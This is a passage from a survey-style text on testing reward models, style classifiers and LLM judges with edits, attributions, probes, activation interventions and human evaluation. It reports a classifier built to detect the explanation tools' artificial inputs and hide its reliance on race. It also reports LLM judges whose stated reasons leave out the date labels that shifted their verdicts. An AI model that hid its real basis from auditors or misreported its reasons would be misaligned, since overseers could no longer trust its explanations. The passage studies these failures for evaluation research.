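In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an LLM to compare two answers and make open-ended suggestions about which features made a reward model score one higher. They tested each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score.

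Researchers tested three explanations for each of 300 pairs of answers. In their best result, 65.3% of explanations passed when the edit added the feature, 58.6% passed when it removed the feature, and 48.4% passed both tests. For the same reward model, 35.6% of the explanations GPT-4o wrote without special training passed both.

When the researchers showed an LLM the two answers and an explanation from the best system, it picked the higher-scoring answer 91.6% of the time. So the explanations usually named a real difference between the answers, but changing that difference often failed to move the score as predicted. A researcher who notices a pattern after reading a few high-scoring and low-scoring texts could easily make the same mistake.

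The two-way test is not conclusive for a single pair. If an irrelevant edit moves each score up or down at random, it will pass both tests about a quarter of the time. A correct explanation can also fail because the LLM made a poor edit. The test is more useful for a feature that can be tried on many pairs, since lucky passes and bad edits then matter less.

### How edits go wrong

**An evaluator may react to any change in wording.** In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the LLM DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions. Its answer changed in 14.9% of cases when they changed the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. The difference was no larger than chance would produce, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias.

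Comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words helps separate the effect of the edited feature from the effect of rewording. When an earlier study of medical LLMs was reanalyzed this way, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect of the patient's gender or the style of the text. The same method did show a clear gender bias when LLMs guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

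A researcher testing an LLM judge for a preference for jargon should also test how often its verdict changes after a neutral paraphrase. This check matters most when the researcher counts changed verdicts, because random changes in both directions add to the count. An average difference in scores, as in RATE, is less affected because random increases and decreases tend to cancel out.

**An edit can change several features at once.** In an example from He and colleagues, an LLM edited answers to the question "Why can cattle fly?" to test whether a reward model favored answers that begin with a direct reply. When the LLM added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer, the answer's score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the original had said, confusingly, that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly", so the new sentence also made the answer much clearer about the facts. In the opposite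 test, the LLM moved the direct reply in a good answer to after the explanation, and the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8. The LLM had also reworded the explanation to begin with what powered flight requires, so either change could have lowered the score.

Rewriting twice doesn't always isolate the feature being tested. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, an answer listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do. GPT-4o made the sentiment negative by changing this to "unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When GPT-4o made the answer positive again, the score rose to 0.109. But only the negative version fails to answer the user's question, so comparing the two rewrites can't show how much of the difference in score comes from sentiment.

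**An edit can produce text that nobody would write.** In one example, someone asked how to fold clothes uniformly, and an assistant asked whether they should all be the same size or perfectly square. The reply has no obvious sentiment, but after GPT-4o rewrote it twice, it asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". A change in score might then reflect the odd phrasing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) points out that edits can also make a text inconsistent when two features usually go together. For example, changing a patient from a woman to a man without removing a mention of pregnancy tests how the evaluator handles a contradiction as well as how it responds to gender.

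Automatic checks can catch many bad edits but not all. He and colleagues had two LLMs rate their edits for how well they changed the intended feature and preserved the rest. The average rating was above 9 out of 10, yet the cattle edits come from the same evaluation. It is still necessary to read a random sample of pairs, preferably without looking at the scores.

**A feature's effect can depend on other features, such as the type of request.** Wang and colleagues found that adding a list changed the reward model's average score by only 0.02 points over a broad mix of requests, but raised it by 2.3 points for requests for how-to guides. Someone who tested only the broad mix would have concluded that lists hardly affect the score.

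Editing one feature at a time can also miss cues that substitute for each other. Suppose a classifier labels a headline as the *Post*'s if it contains either a curly quotation mark or a colon. In a headline with both, removing either one leaves the label unchanged. A researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they determine the label.

To find this out, the researcher has to make four versions of the headline: with both marks, with each one alone, and with neither. If S is the score of each version, the interaction is:

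(S_both − S_colon only) − (S_quotes only − S_neither)

This difference is zero if each mark has the same effect with or without the other. If a *Post* label counts as 1 and any other label as 0, the difference here is (1 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −1. The number of versions doubles with each extra feature. Ten features would need 1,024 versions of every headline, so in practice researchers can test only the combinations they have reason to suspect.

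## Explaining decisions with feature attributions and internal activations

Edits can test only the features that a researcher thinks to change. Explanation methods instead use the classifier itself to list the words or internal components that seem to matter for a label. Some of these methods need only the classifier's scores, while others need its weights or its activations, which are the numbers a network calculates as it processes a text.

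| Method | What it needs | What it computes | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, SHAP | Scores for altered copies of a text | Each word's share of the score | These words affect the score when altered in this way |
| Integrated gradients | The weights and a blank text for comparison | Each word's share of the score | These words account for the difference from this blank text |
| Surrogate model | Many texts with the classifier's labels | A simple rule that predicts the labels | The labels follow this pattern |
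| Sparse autoencoder | Activations for many texts | Patterns that recur in the activations | These patterns were active |
| Probe | Activations, and texts labeled for some property | A small classifier for that property | The activations contain this information |
| Intervention | The ability to change activations mid-run | The change in the verdict | This component can affect the verdict |

### Dividing a score among the words

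LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one label at a time. It makes many copies of the text with different words deleted and gets the classifier's score for each. It then fits a weighted sum to the scores, where each z is 1 if the copy keeps a word and 0 if it doesn't:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Copies closer to the original have more influence on the fit. A word gets a large positive weight if deleting it usually lowers the score.

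"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high weights to words from the posts' headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Someone who saw this explanation would know to remove the headers and test the classifier again.

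SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A feature's share is the average amount it adds to the score, over every order in which one could add the features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the score when only the features in set S are present, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i.

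Suppose a headline contains a curly quotation mark, a colon and a politician's nickname. The classifier gives every headline 0.1, adds 0.6 if there is a curly quotation mark or a colon (but no more if there are both), and adds 0.2 for the nickname. This headline scores 0.9. The quotation mark's share comes from four comparisons:

| Features already present | Score without the mark | Score with the mark | Gain | Weight |
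|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| Colon | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Nickname | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/6 |
| Colon and nickname | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 0.6/3 + 0.6/6 = 0.3. The colon also gets 0.3 and the nickname gets 0.2, so the three values add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. SHAP does better here than deleting one feature at a time, which would have suggested that neither punctuation mark mattered.

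But SHAP would give the same shares for a different classifier that adds 0.3 for the quotation mark and another 0.3 for the colon. Removing the quotation mark would lower that classifier's score by 0.3 but wouldn't change the first classifier's score, so a Shapley value doesn't predict what an edit will do. The amount of calculation also grows quickly with the length of the text. A 20-word headline has more than a million sets of words, so SHAP usually estimates the shares from a sample or uses a shortcut that suits the type of model.

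Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), needs the classifier's weights. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an input number changes slightly. That can mislead when the score has levelled off. If a score rises with an input up to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at 2 is zero, although the input clearly raised the score. The method instead averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

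IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, so the input is credited with 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole rise in the score. For text, the inputs are lists of numbers that each represent a word, and the baseline is often a blank. Most points on the line between a blank and "minister" don't correspond to any word.

### How attributions go wrong

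All three methods need a version of the text without a given word, and the result is often something nobody would write. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a classifier that judged real records by a person's race but switched to a harmless feature when it detected the artificial records that the explanation methods create. LIME, and less reliably SHAP, attributed the classifier's decisions to the harmless feature. An ordinary style classifier isn't designed to mislead, but it may well treat a headline with half its words missing differently from a real one.

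Attribution methods also often disagree about which features matter most, as Krishna, Han and colleagues found when they compared six of them, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Methods can disagree and still be correct, because they define importance differently. With the "quotation mark or colon" classifier, the quotation mark has an importance of 0 when measured by deleting it and 0.3 when measured with SHAP. A researcher who tries several methods and reports the one with the most sensible list is therefore choosing a definition of importance after seeing the results.

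An explanation can even have little to do with what the classifier learned. For *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, so the classifiers could no longer recognise anything. Two popular explanation methods still highlighted almost the same parts of each picture, mostly its edges. The same test applies to text classifiers. If a method ranks the same words highest after the classifier's weights are randomised, the ranking reflects the text rather than what the classifier learned.

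A faithful explanation names what actually drove the classifier's decision, even if that was something silly. Asking whether an explanation makes sense tests only whether it is plausible. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) studies a classifier that predicts the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Experts objected to the passages that explanation methods picked out. From their objections alone, we can't tell whether the methods failed to find the passages the classifier used or correctly identified passages that the classifier was wrong to use.

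Attributions are therefore most useful for suggesting what to edit or remove before running the classifier again.

### Fitting a simple model to a judge's verdicts

A surrogate is a simple model that predicts a complicated model's labels. LIME fits a new one for each text, but a surrogate can also cover a whole collection. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted one to each of 21 LLM judges, using 50,013 pairs of answers. They asked each judge which answer was better overall. They also asked it, in separate prompts, which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. Logistic regression then predicted the overall choice from the attribute judgments:

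probability of choosing A ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is the judge's comparison on one attribute, each w is that attribute's weight, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

The surrogates predicted about 82% of the judges' choices. Each judge's weights were stable when the researchers refitted them on different halves of the data, but the weights differed between judges. For example, Gemma-3-27B's weights were higher for empathy than for correctness. These differences help explain why two judges sometimes chose different winners even though they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons in those cases. In one comparison, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, although all of them found the same plan more specific.

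Agreement was lower than that average on some important attributes. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. So judges differ in how they assess the answers' attributes as well as in how much they value those attributes.

Cao and colleagues say that the weights describe a judge's behavior, not its internal computation. If empathetic answers also tend to be longer, empathy may get a high weight because the judge favors longer answers. The judge also supplies the inputs, and it may rate an answer as clearer if it prefers that answer overall. The surrogate doesn't fit about 18% of the choices, which could include the odd cases a researcher wants to explain.

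Better predictions don't guarantee that the weights are right either. After the researchers gave the LLM Qwen3.5-4B a rubric based on six important attributes, it agreed more often with the reference labels, but its fitted weights moved further from the ones that best predicted those labels.

### Finding readable features in a reward model

The methods so far use only the evaluator's inputs and outputs. A researcher with access to its activations can also study its internal processing, but the activations aren't labeled with what they represent. At each layer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model represents each token (a word or part of a word) with 4,096 numbers, and any one of them may respond to several features of the text.

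A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite these numbers in a more readable form. It has a large dictionary of features, and learns to reconstruct each set of activations from only a few of them. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built one into a reward model. For activations x, it computes:

- feature strengths: z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))
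- reconstruction: x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, and training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Their dictionary for the 8-billion-parameter model had 65,536 features, with at most 192 active at once. The reward model then discards the layers after that point and scores the answer with a weighted sum:

reward = Σ zᵢwᵢ

We can calculate exactly how much each feature adds to the score. Feature 58353 has a weight of 0.000801, so at a strength of 2.5 it adds 0.0020. Its meaning is much less certain. GPT-4o described texts that activated it as technical or analytical, with calculations and programming, but two of the three examples in the paper also end with a final answer in a box. The feature could be responding partly to this formatting. Adding and removing boxes would help settle this.

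Researchers can also apply a sparse autoencoder to an existing reward model, as *SAFER* (2025) does to look for safety-related features. Comparing features between high-scoring and low-scoring texts again raises the problem of confounds. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compared 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning, and the high-reward ones were typically longer. A feature that is more active in them may track good reasoning, length, or whether the solution was finished.

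### What probes can recover from a judge

A probe is a small classifier trained on another model's activations. If it can predict a property of the text, the activations contain information about that property. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) uses probes to examine whether LLM judges that choose the wrong answer still hold the information needed to choose the right one. The study covers 64 evaluators whose weights are public.

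The main test was the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the answer that looks better is the worse one. Fifty judges compared each pair of answers in both orders. The table gives average agreement with the human labels; guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| The judges' verdicts | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe on the judges' activations | 84.6% |
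| Probe after removing nine surface features | 68.6% |
| The same, trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

The probe had an advantage in this comparison (45.6% versus 84.6%) because it learned from human labels for other pairs in the same benchmark, where the shorter answer is usually right. A rule that only compares lengths scores within five percentage points of the probe.

The 68.6% figure is therefore more informative. Mukherjee and Sitaram got it after using regression to remove what nine features, including length, position and formatting, could predict about the activations. The probe still did much better than with shuffled labels. It also reached 68.4% on a subset balanced for length, where the judges' verdicts were right 48.2% of the time. So the activations contain information about which answer is better beyond the features the researchers measured, though it could include shortcuts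 they didn't measure.

The probes weren't much use where length carried little information. On JudgeBench, a rule based on length was right only 52% of the time, and a probe did no better than averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders. Across eight benchmarks, the probes' gain over the verdicts tended to be larger where the length rule was more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.90). The probes also didn't always transfer between benchmarks. One trained on LLMBar did worse than the judges' own verdicts on RewardBench 2.

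### Changing activations to see what happens

A probe only reads activations. To find out whether they affect the verdict, Mukherjee and Sitaram changed them in 41 of the judges while the models were running. They did this in three ways:

- **Patching** copies in activations from another run, such as one with the two answers in the opposite order.
- **Ablation** removes a component or a pattern in the activations.
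- **Steering** pushes the activations further in a chosen direction.

Patching began to reverse verdicts about 58% of the way through a typical judge's layers, but the verdict only became readable at about 91%. The 58% figure is approximate because the researchers tried ten depths on at most a dozen pairs per judge.

They also found parts of the network behind two known biases. Some judges favor an answer because it comes first or second. Removing a few attention heads, the components that move information between words, reduced this bias by 33% to 54%, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing a direction associated with length took the measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection. But the judges then agreed with people no more often than before, so fixing a known bias doesn't necessarily make an evaluator more accurate.

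In these experiments, Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested direct logit attribution, a common method that credits each component with what it adds directly to the final verdict. Its ranking of components had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effect of removing each one. Attribution typically peaked at layer 30, while removal had its largest effect at layer 18. The results differed because components also affect the verdict through later components, and these indirect routes carried 82% of the effect behind the biases.

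This result shows that an attribution can add up correctly and still mostly miss the components that matter. It doesn't apply directly to SHAP or LIME, which divide the score among words and count indirect effects when they rerun the classifier. Comparisons with random components are also important. For reward models, the researchers first found a correlation of 0.97, but this check showed that it was an artifact, and the corrected figure was 0.32.

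### Information that is present, influential or used

Mukherjee and Sitaram keep three claims apart, and the difference matters for any study that looks inside an evaluator. Take the claim that a headline classifier relies on colons:

- **The information can be decoded.** A probe on the classifier's activations can tell whether a headline has a colon. A network that reads punctuation will often represent colons whether or not they affect its labels.
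- **The component can influence the verdict.** Pushing the activations in the "colon" direction changes the label. But the push may be much stronger than the effect of any real colon.
- **The classifier used the information.** On ordinary headlines, the presence of a colon helped determine the label.

Their study of LLM judges shows that probes can decode which answer people prefer and that certain components can change the verdict. It doesn't show that the judges used the information the probes found, so the researchers avoid saying that a judge "knows" the right answer. They also found almost no correlation (0.06) between how early a judge's verdict could be changed and how much a probe improved on that verdict.

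The evidence for length comes closer to showing that the judges use the feature, because removing the length direction reduced a bias they showed on ordinary answers. But the removal may have taken out other information too. For a feature that is easy to edit, such as a colon, changing the text is a more direct test of whether a judge uses it than changing the activations.

### Are individual neurons readable after all?

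Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Several studies in 2026 found that this problem is smaller than researchers had thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control how a model matched verbs to their subjects, and that describing a computation took no more neurons than autoencoder features.

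In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the LLM Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents write short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given a neuron's description, another LLM could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

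The inputs that activate a neuron may not reveal its effect on the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John" for two unrelated inputs, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. They found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

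Even if each neuron is readable, a full account of one verdict could involve far too many neurons for anyone to read. Tigges and colleagues did find that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep the rise in error within that same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons for each token.

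These studies looked at general-purpose LLMs rather than evaluators, but they make it more practical to inspect a style classifier or reward model without training an autoencoder first. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

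### An LLM judge's own reasons

Explanations are easiest to get from LLM judges, because a researcher can just ask for them. But the stated reasons may include things that had little effect on the verdict, like the dates that Claude Opus 5.5 cited, and may leave out things that did affect it.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) tested this by falsely labelling one answer in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapping the labels. On a set of creative writing, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points towards the answer labelled 2025, and Gemini's by 4. The judges' written justifications never mentioned the labels. Faithful justifications would have mentioned them in at least some cases, although the labels probably didn't decide most of GPT-4o's verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found in a broader set of tests that judges rarely acknowledged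 such cues, even when their verdicts changed sharply.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, examined the reasons judges gave for their verdicts. The judges compared summaries by LLMs with summaries by older programs, under correct labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges or no labels. The texts stayed the same, so a judge that relied on them should have given the same verdicts and similar reasons each time. Instead, the explanations shifted towards what the labels suggested.

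Making the judge work in a fixed order made both its verdicts and its reasons more stable. The judge first wrote notes on each summary with quotations from the source, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer change. Stable reasons can still be unfaithful, since a judge that called every winner "clearer and more accurate" would give perfectly stable reasons regardless of how it chose them.

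*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible written rationale can help generate hypotheses or summarize a pattern, although it doesn't show what caused the decision. Researchers can then test the hypotheses with edits, as He and colleagues did for reward models.

Even a faithful explanation may not help someone who wants to change the result. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) argues that when people's requests are turned down, an explanation can state the rule correctly without telling them what would get the request approved.

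### Using an interpretable model from the start

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks researchers should avoid most of these problems by not using black boxes where the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and users don't know which cases those are.

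Rudin also disputes the idea that interpretable models are usually less accurate, especially when the data already consists of meaningful features. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and number of past crimes was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that some American courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending.

One objection to using readable models to evaluate text is that the meaningful features may not be countable. A program can count colons and measure sentence length, but no simple count shows whether a headline is ironic. A researcher who insists on a readable model might measure only the parts of style that are easy to count. The researcher would then know what the evaluator measures, but would be wrong to call it style.

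The evidence supports using simple, readable classifiers for some tasks and neural ones for others. Simple classifiers did well at separating human from AI text in Shan and colleagues' study, and at telling the three French authors apart. A neural classifier would have to beat results like these to justify its opacity. But on text that LLMs had only edited, Shan and colleagues' countable features did much worse than a neural detector. The scores alone don't show whether that detector was relying on style.

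A model that people can read can still rely on shortcuts. A rule that assigns a headline to *Il Giornale* because it contains a colon is transparent, but it might have nothing to do with what anyone means by the newspaper's style. Because the rule is readable, though, a researcher can see the colon in it, delete it and measure how much accuracy is lost.

In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026), an LLM compares pairs of texts and describes how they differ. The program groups these descriptions into named features, and a statistical model uses the comparisons to score each text on each feature. The model also accounts for the LLM's tendency to favor the first or second text and to mention some features more than others.

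In a test on 200 artificial cover letters with known differences, such as years of experience and programming languages, the method recovered all the relevant features. An LLM that read the whole collection at once missed some features and failed to distinguish others. On real online debates, the named features predicted which arguments were persuasive about as well as established methods did. So a model can use features that are hard to count and still have a final step that people can read.

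The LLM that makes the comparisons is still a black box, and might call a headline ironic because it contains quotation marks. But a claim about one named feature is easier to check than an overall style label. For example, the Italian annotators who could barely tell which newspaper a headline came from might well have agreed on whether it was ironic.

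## Designing a human evaluation that can test the classifier

The most direct way to check an evaluator is to ask people about the same texts. For some constructs, people's responses are what the researcher wants to measure. For example, a headline is inviting if it makes readers want to open the article, so a classifier can at best predict what readers would say. Authorship, however, has a correct answer regardless of what readers think, and a classifier may be better than they are at identifying it.

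People can also mark the passages that influenced them and give their reasons, but LLM judges can now do the same. Desai and colleagues asked several LLMs to quote evidence for their verdicts on who wrote a text. The models largely cited the same evidence, though they agreed less on which piece had decided the verdict. A researcher therefore still needs people to find out how readers respond, but not just to get reasons.

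### What to ask

The question put to readers should name the property that the classifier is supposed to measure, and each property needs its own question. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed readers pairs of excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by an LLM, both imitating the same novelist. They asked which was closer to the novelist's style and, separately, which was better written. When the LLMs were given only a prompt, general readers were evenly split on style but clearly favored the LLMs on quality. If the researchers had asked only which excerpt was better, they could have mistaken a preference about quality for a judgment about style.

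People can rate one text at a time or choose between two. Choosing is usually easier. For example, when readers judge which of two newspapers a headline came from, a standard model of perception assumes that each headline gives them an impression that leans towards one paper or the other, with some random variation. Under this model, someone who is right about 58% of single headlines would be right about 61% of the time when shown one headline from each paper. But a choice shows only which text is closer to the target, so people may choose a bad imitation of Proust because the other is worse. Including real passages by Proust among the options shows how far the chosen imitation falls short.

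Researchers haven't settled on whether judges should rate texts separately or compare them. *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) covers 97 papers, 69 of which used human judges. To measure style, 40 papers used separate ratings, most often on a five-point scale, and 12 used comparisons. The review cites evidence that comparisons can be more reliable, but also evidence from machine translation that people rating single texts agree more when they use a continuous scale instead of a five-point or seven-point one.

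Only 19% of the papers reused an earlier protocol for judging style. The rest wrote their own or didn't mention a source, and their names for the property included "attribute compatibility" and "style transfer intensity". If two systems score 3.9 and 3.6 for style in different papers, the gap may come entirely from the wording of the question. Reusing a published protocol, where a suitable one exists, avoids this.

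Asking people to mark passages can reveal agreement that an overall label misses. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three professional copy-editors read the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers to questions. They said whether each text was "slop", a popular term for low-quality text that seems to come from an AI, then highlighted passages with faults such as irrelevance, repetition or an unsuitable tone. Their agreement on the label was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.12 and 0.11 for each pair of editors, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with another's (a precision of 0.64 to 0.80).

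These results suggest that the editors noticed many of the same faults but disagreed about how many faults make an article slop. But the contrast is smaller than it looks, because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance and the overlap figure doesn't. If one editor highlights half an article, another editor's highlights will often overlap with those by chance. A researcher can estimate this chance overlap by moving each editor's highlights to random places in the same article and measuring the overlap again.

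The researcher can also use the passages readers mark to test the classifier. If several readers highlight the same paragraph as the least Proustian in an imitation, the researcher can rewrite that paragraph and see whether the classifier's score rises.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked annotators for a label, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, highlighted passages and a paragraph of explanation. Having to explain a label also makes it harder to skim the text. In an earlier study that they cite, online workers spent only seconds on long texts they were supposed to read. Collecting this much detail is affordable on a small scale. At $2 per text, the whole study cost about $4,900.

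### Whom to ask

Early results on whether people can detect AI text were discouraging. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) had 780 untrained online workers judge five passages each. Workers who saw text by people and by GPT-2, a 2019 model, were right 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3, released in 2020, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than guessing, yet these workers said they were "definitely" sure about as often as the GPT-2 group. In explaining their judgments, workers disagreed about whether formality, clarity and spelling mistakes were signs of a human or a machine.

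Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training. The most successful had workers label three practice texts and see the answers with explanations. This raised accuracy to about 55%, but the improvement wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

Today's readers might do better than readers in 2021, most of whom had seen very little LLM text. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes that people still can't tell machine-written news from human-written news, but its evidence is weak. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so only about 46 judgments were of human text. All six LLMs were also old by 2026, and the newest was GPT-4o.

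Knowing the subject matter isn't enough either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. In two smaller studies in the review, running coaches and university instructors also had trouble telling AI-written from human-written material in their own fields.

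Experience with LLM writing seems to matter much more. Russell and colleagues began with 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Four people who didn't use LLMs, or didn't use them for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles but also about 52% of the human ones. They still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. Five people who often used LLMs for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones.

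The researchers gave these five experts 240 more articles, including some paraphrased by an LLM and some written by OpenAI's o1-pro with instructions to avoid known signs of AI writing. The experts' majority vote was wrong on only one of all 300 articles, and that one was among the later 240. The researchers had recruited four of the experts because the first had done so well on the opening batch, so the later articles are the fairer test.

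The table shows the cues that the experts mentioned most often in their explanations.

| Cue | Share of explanations | What the experts noticed in AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words, such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only … but also", and examples in threes |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Few errors, and few dashes or ellipses |
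| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without surprises or humor |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound formal and alike |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation or irrelevant detail |

The experts' explanations, like an LLM judge's reasons, may not describe what produced their verdicts. The articles written to avoid signs of AI partly test this. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 42.3% of their correct explanations for these articles, down from 57.1% for ordinary o1-pro articles, but their majority vote was right every time. So vocabulary may well have influenced the experts, but they didn't depend on it.

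Cues like these go out of date. The experts regarded dashes as a human habit, but the LLMs in Desai and colleagues' study identified Claude's news articles partly by the spaces around its dashes. An expert can also fail suddenly when a new model appears. One of the five caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those it wrote to avoid detection. This expert had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Researchers should therefore test judges on examples of known origin, including text from the same generator they will evaluate.

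One result with a newer model suggests that teaching can help people notice differences that are hard to see. Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026), in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, compared introductions to linguistics papers with versions by Claude Opus 4.8. They taught a student a standard scheme for analysing introductions, in which an author describes a field, points out a gap in it and presents the new study. They also told the student how LLMs tend to use these steps differently from people. For instance, people quite often leave a step out, while LLMs nearly always include all three.

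The student judged 108 of 120 introductions correctly, and cited the structure of the argument as a reason for 118 of the judgments and writing style for only 15. Claude wrote half of its introductions from a prompt that explained the same scheme, and the other half from an ordinary prompt. The student identified all 30 of the first group as Claude's and 24 of the 30 in the second.

The test had only one reader, and no untaught reader judged the same texts, so we can't tell how much the teaching helped. The student also saw both versions of each paper's introduction, and the advice about LLMs' habits came from a collection that included these introductions. A stronger test would use several taught and untaught readers and a new set of papers.

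The people who are best at spotting AI text aren't necessarily the right judges of quality or style. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, people and LLMs imitated novelists. Trained writers strongly preferred the human-written imitations to those from prompted LLMs, by odds of about six to one on style, while general readers had no preference. After the researchers trained an LLM on each novelist's complete works, both groups preferred the LLM's imitations. On style, the trained writers had an estimated 74% chance of choosing the LLM's version, and the general readers had an 80% chance. If the evaluation is meant to measure what the book-buying public likes, general readers are the right judges, even if they are poor at spotting AI.

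*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar comparison. The gap between experts and general readers in how often they preferred the AI's writing for quality fell from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points after the extra training. The paper interprets this as a sign that even trained writers could no longer distinguish AI writing from human writing. But in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained writers' agreement about which excerpt was better written rose from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67 after the extra training. If they couldn't tell the excerpts apart, they would have agreed only by chance. The trained writers could therefore tell the excerpts apart and often preferred the machine's, though they may not have known which one that was.

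Researchers who recruit judges online also have to make sure the judges don't hand the task to a chatbot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters suspected that LLMs had written 17.9% of the answers to an online survey. If a similar share of an evaluation's judges used LLMs, some of the "human" ratings would come from LLMs.

Many papers report too little for readers to assess any of this. Among the evaluations that Briakou and colleagues reviewed, 45% didn't make clear who the judges were. Of those that used crowd workers, only 31% described any quality control.

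### How many texts and how many judges

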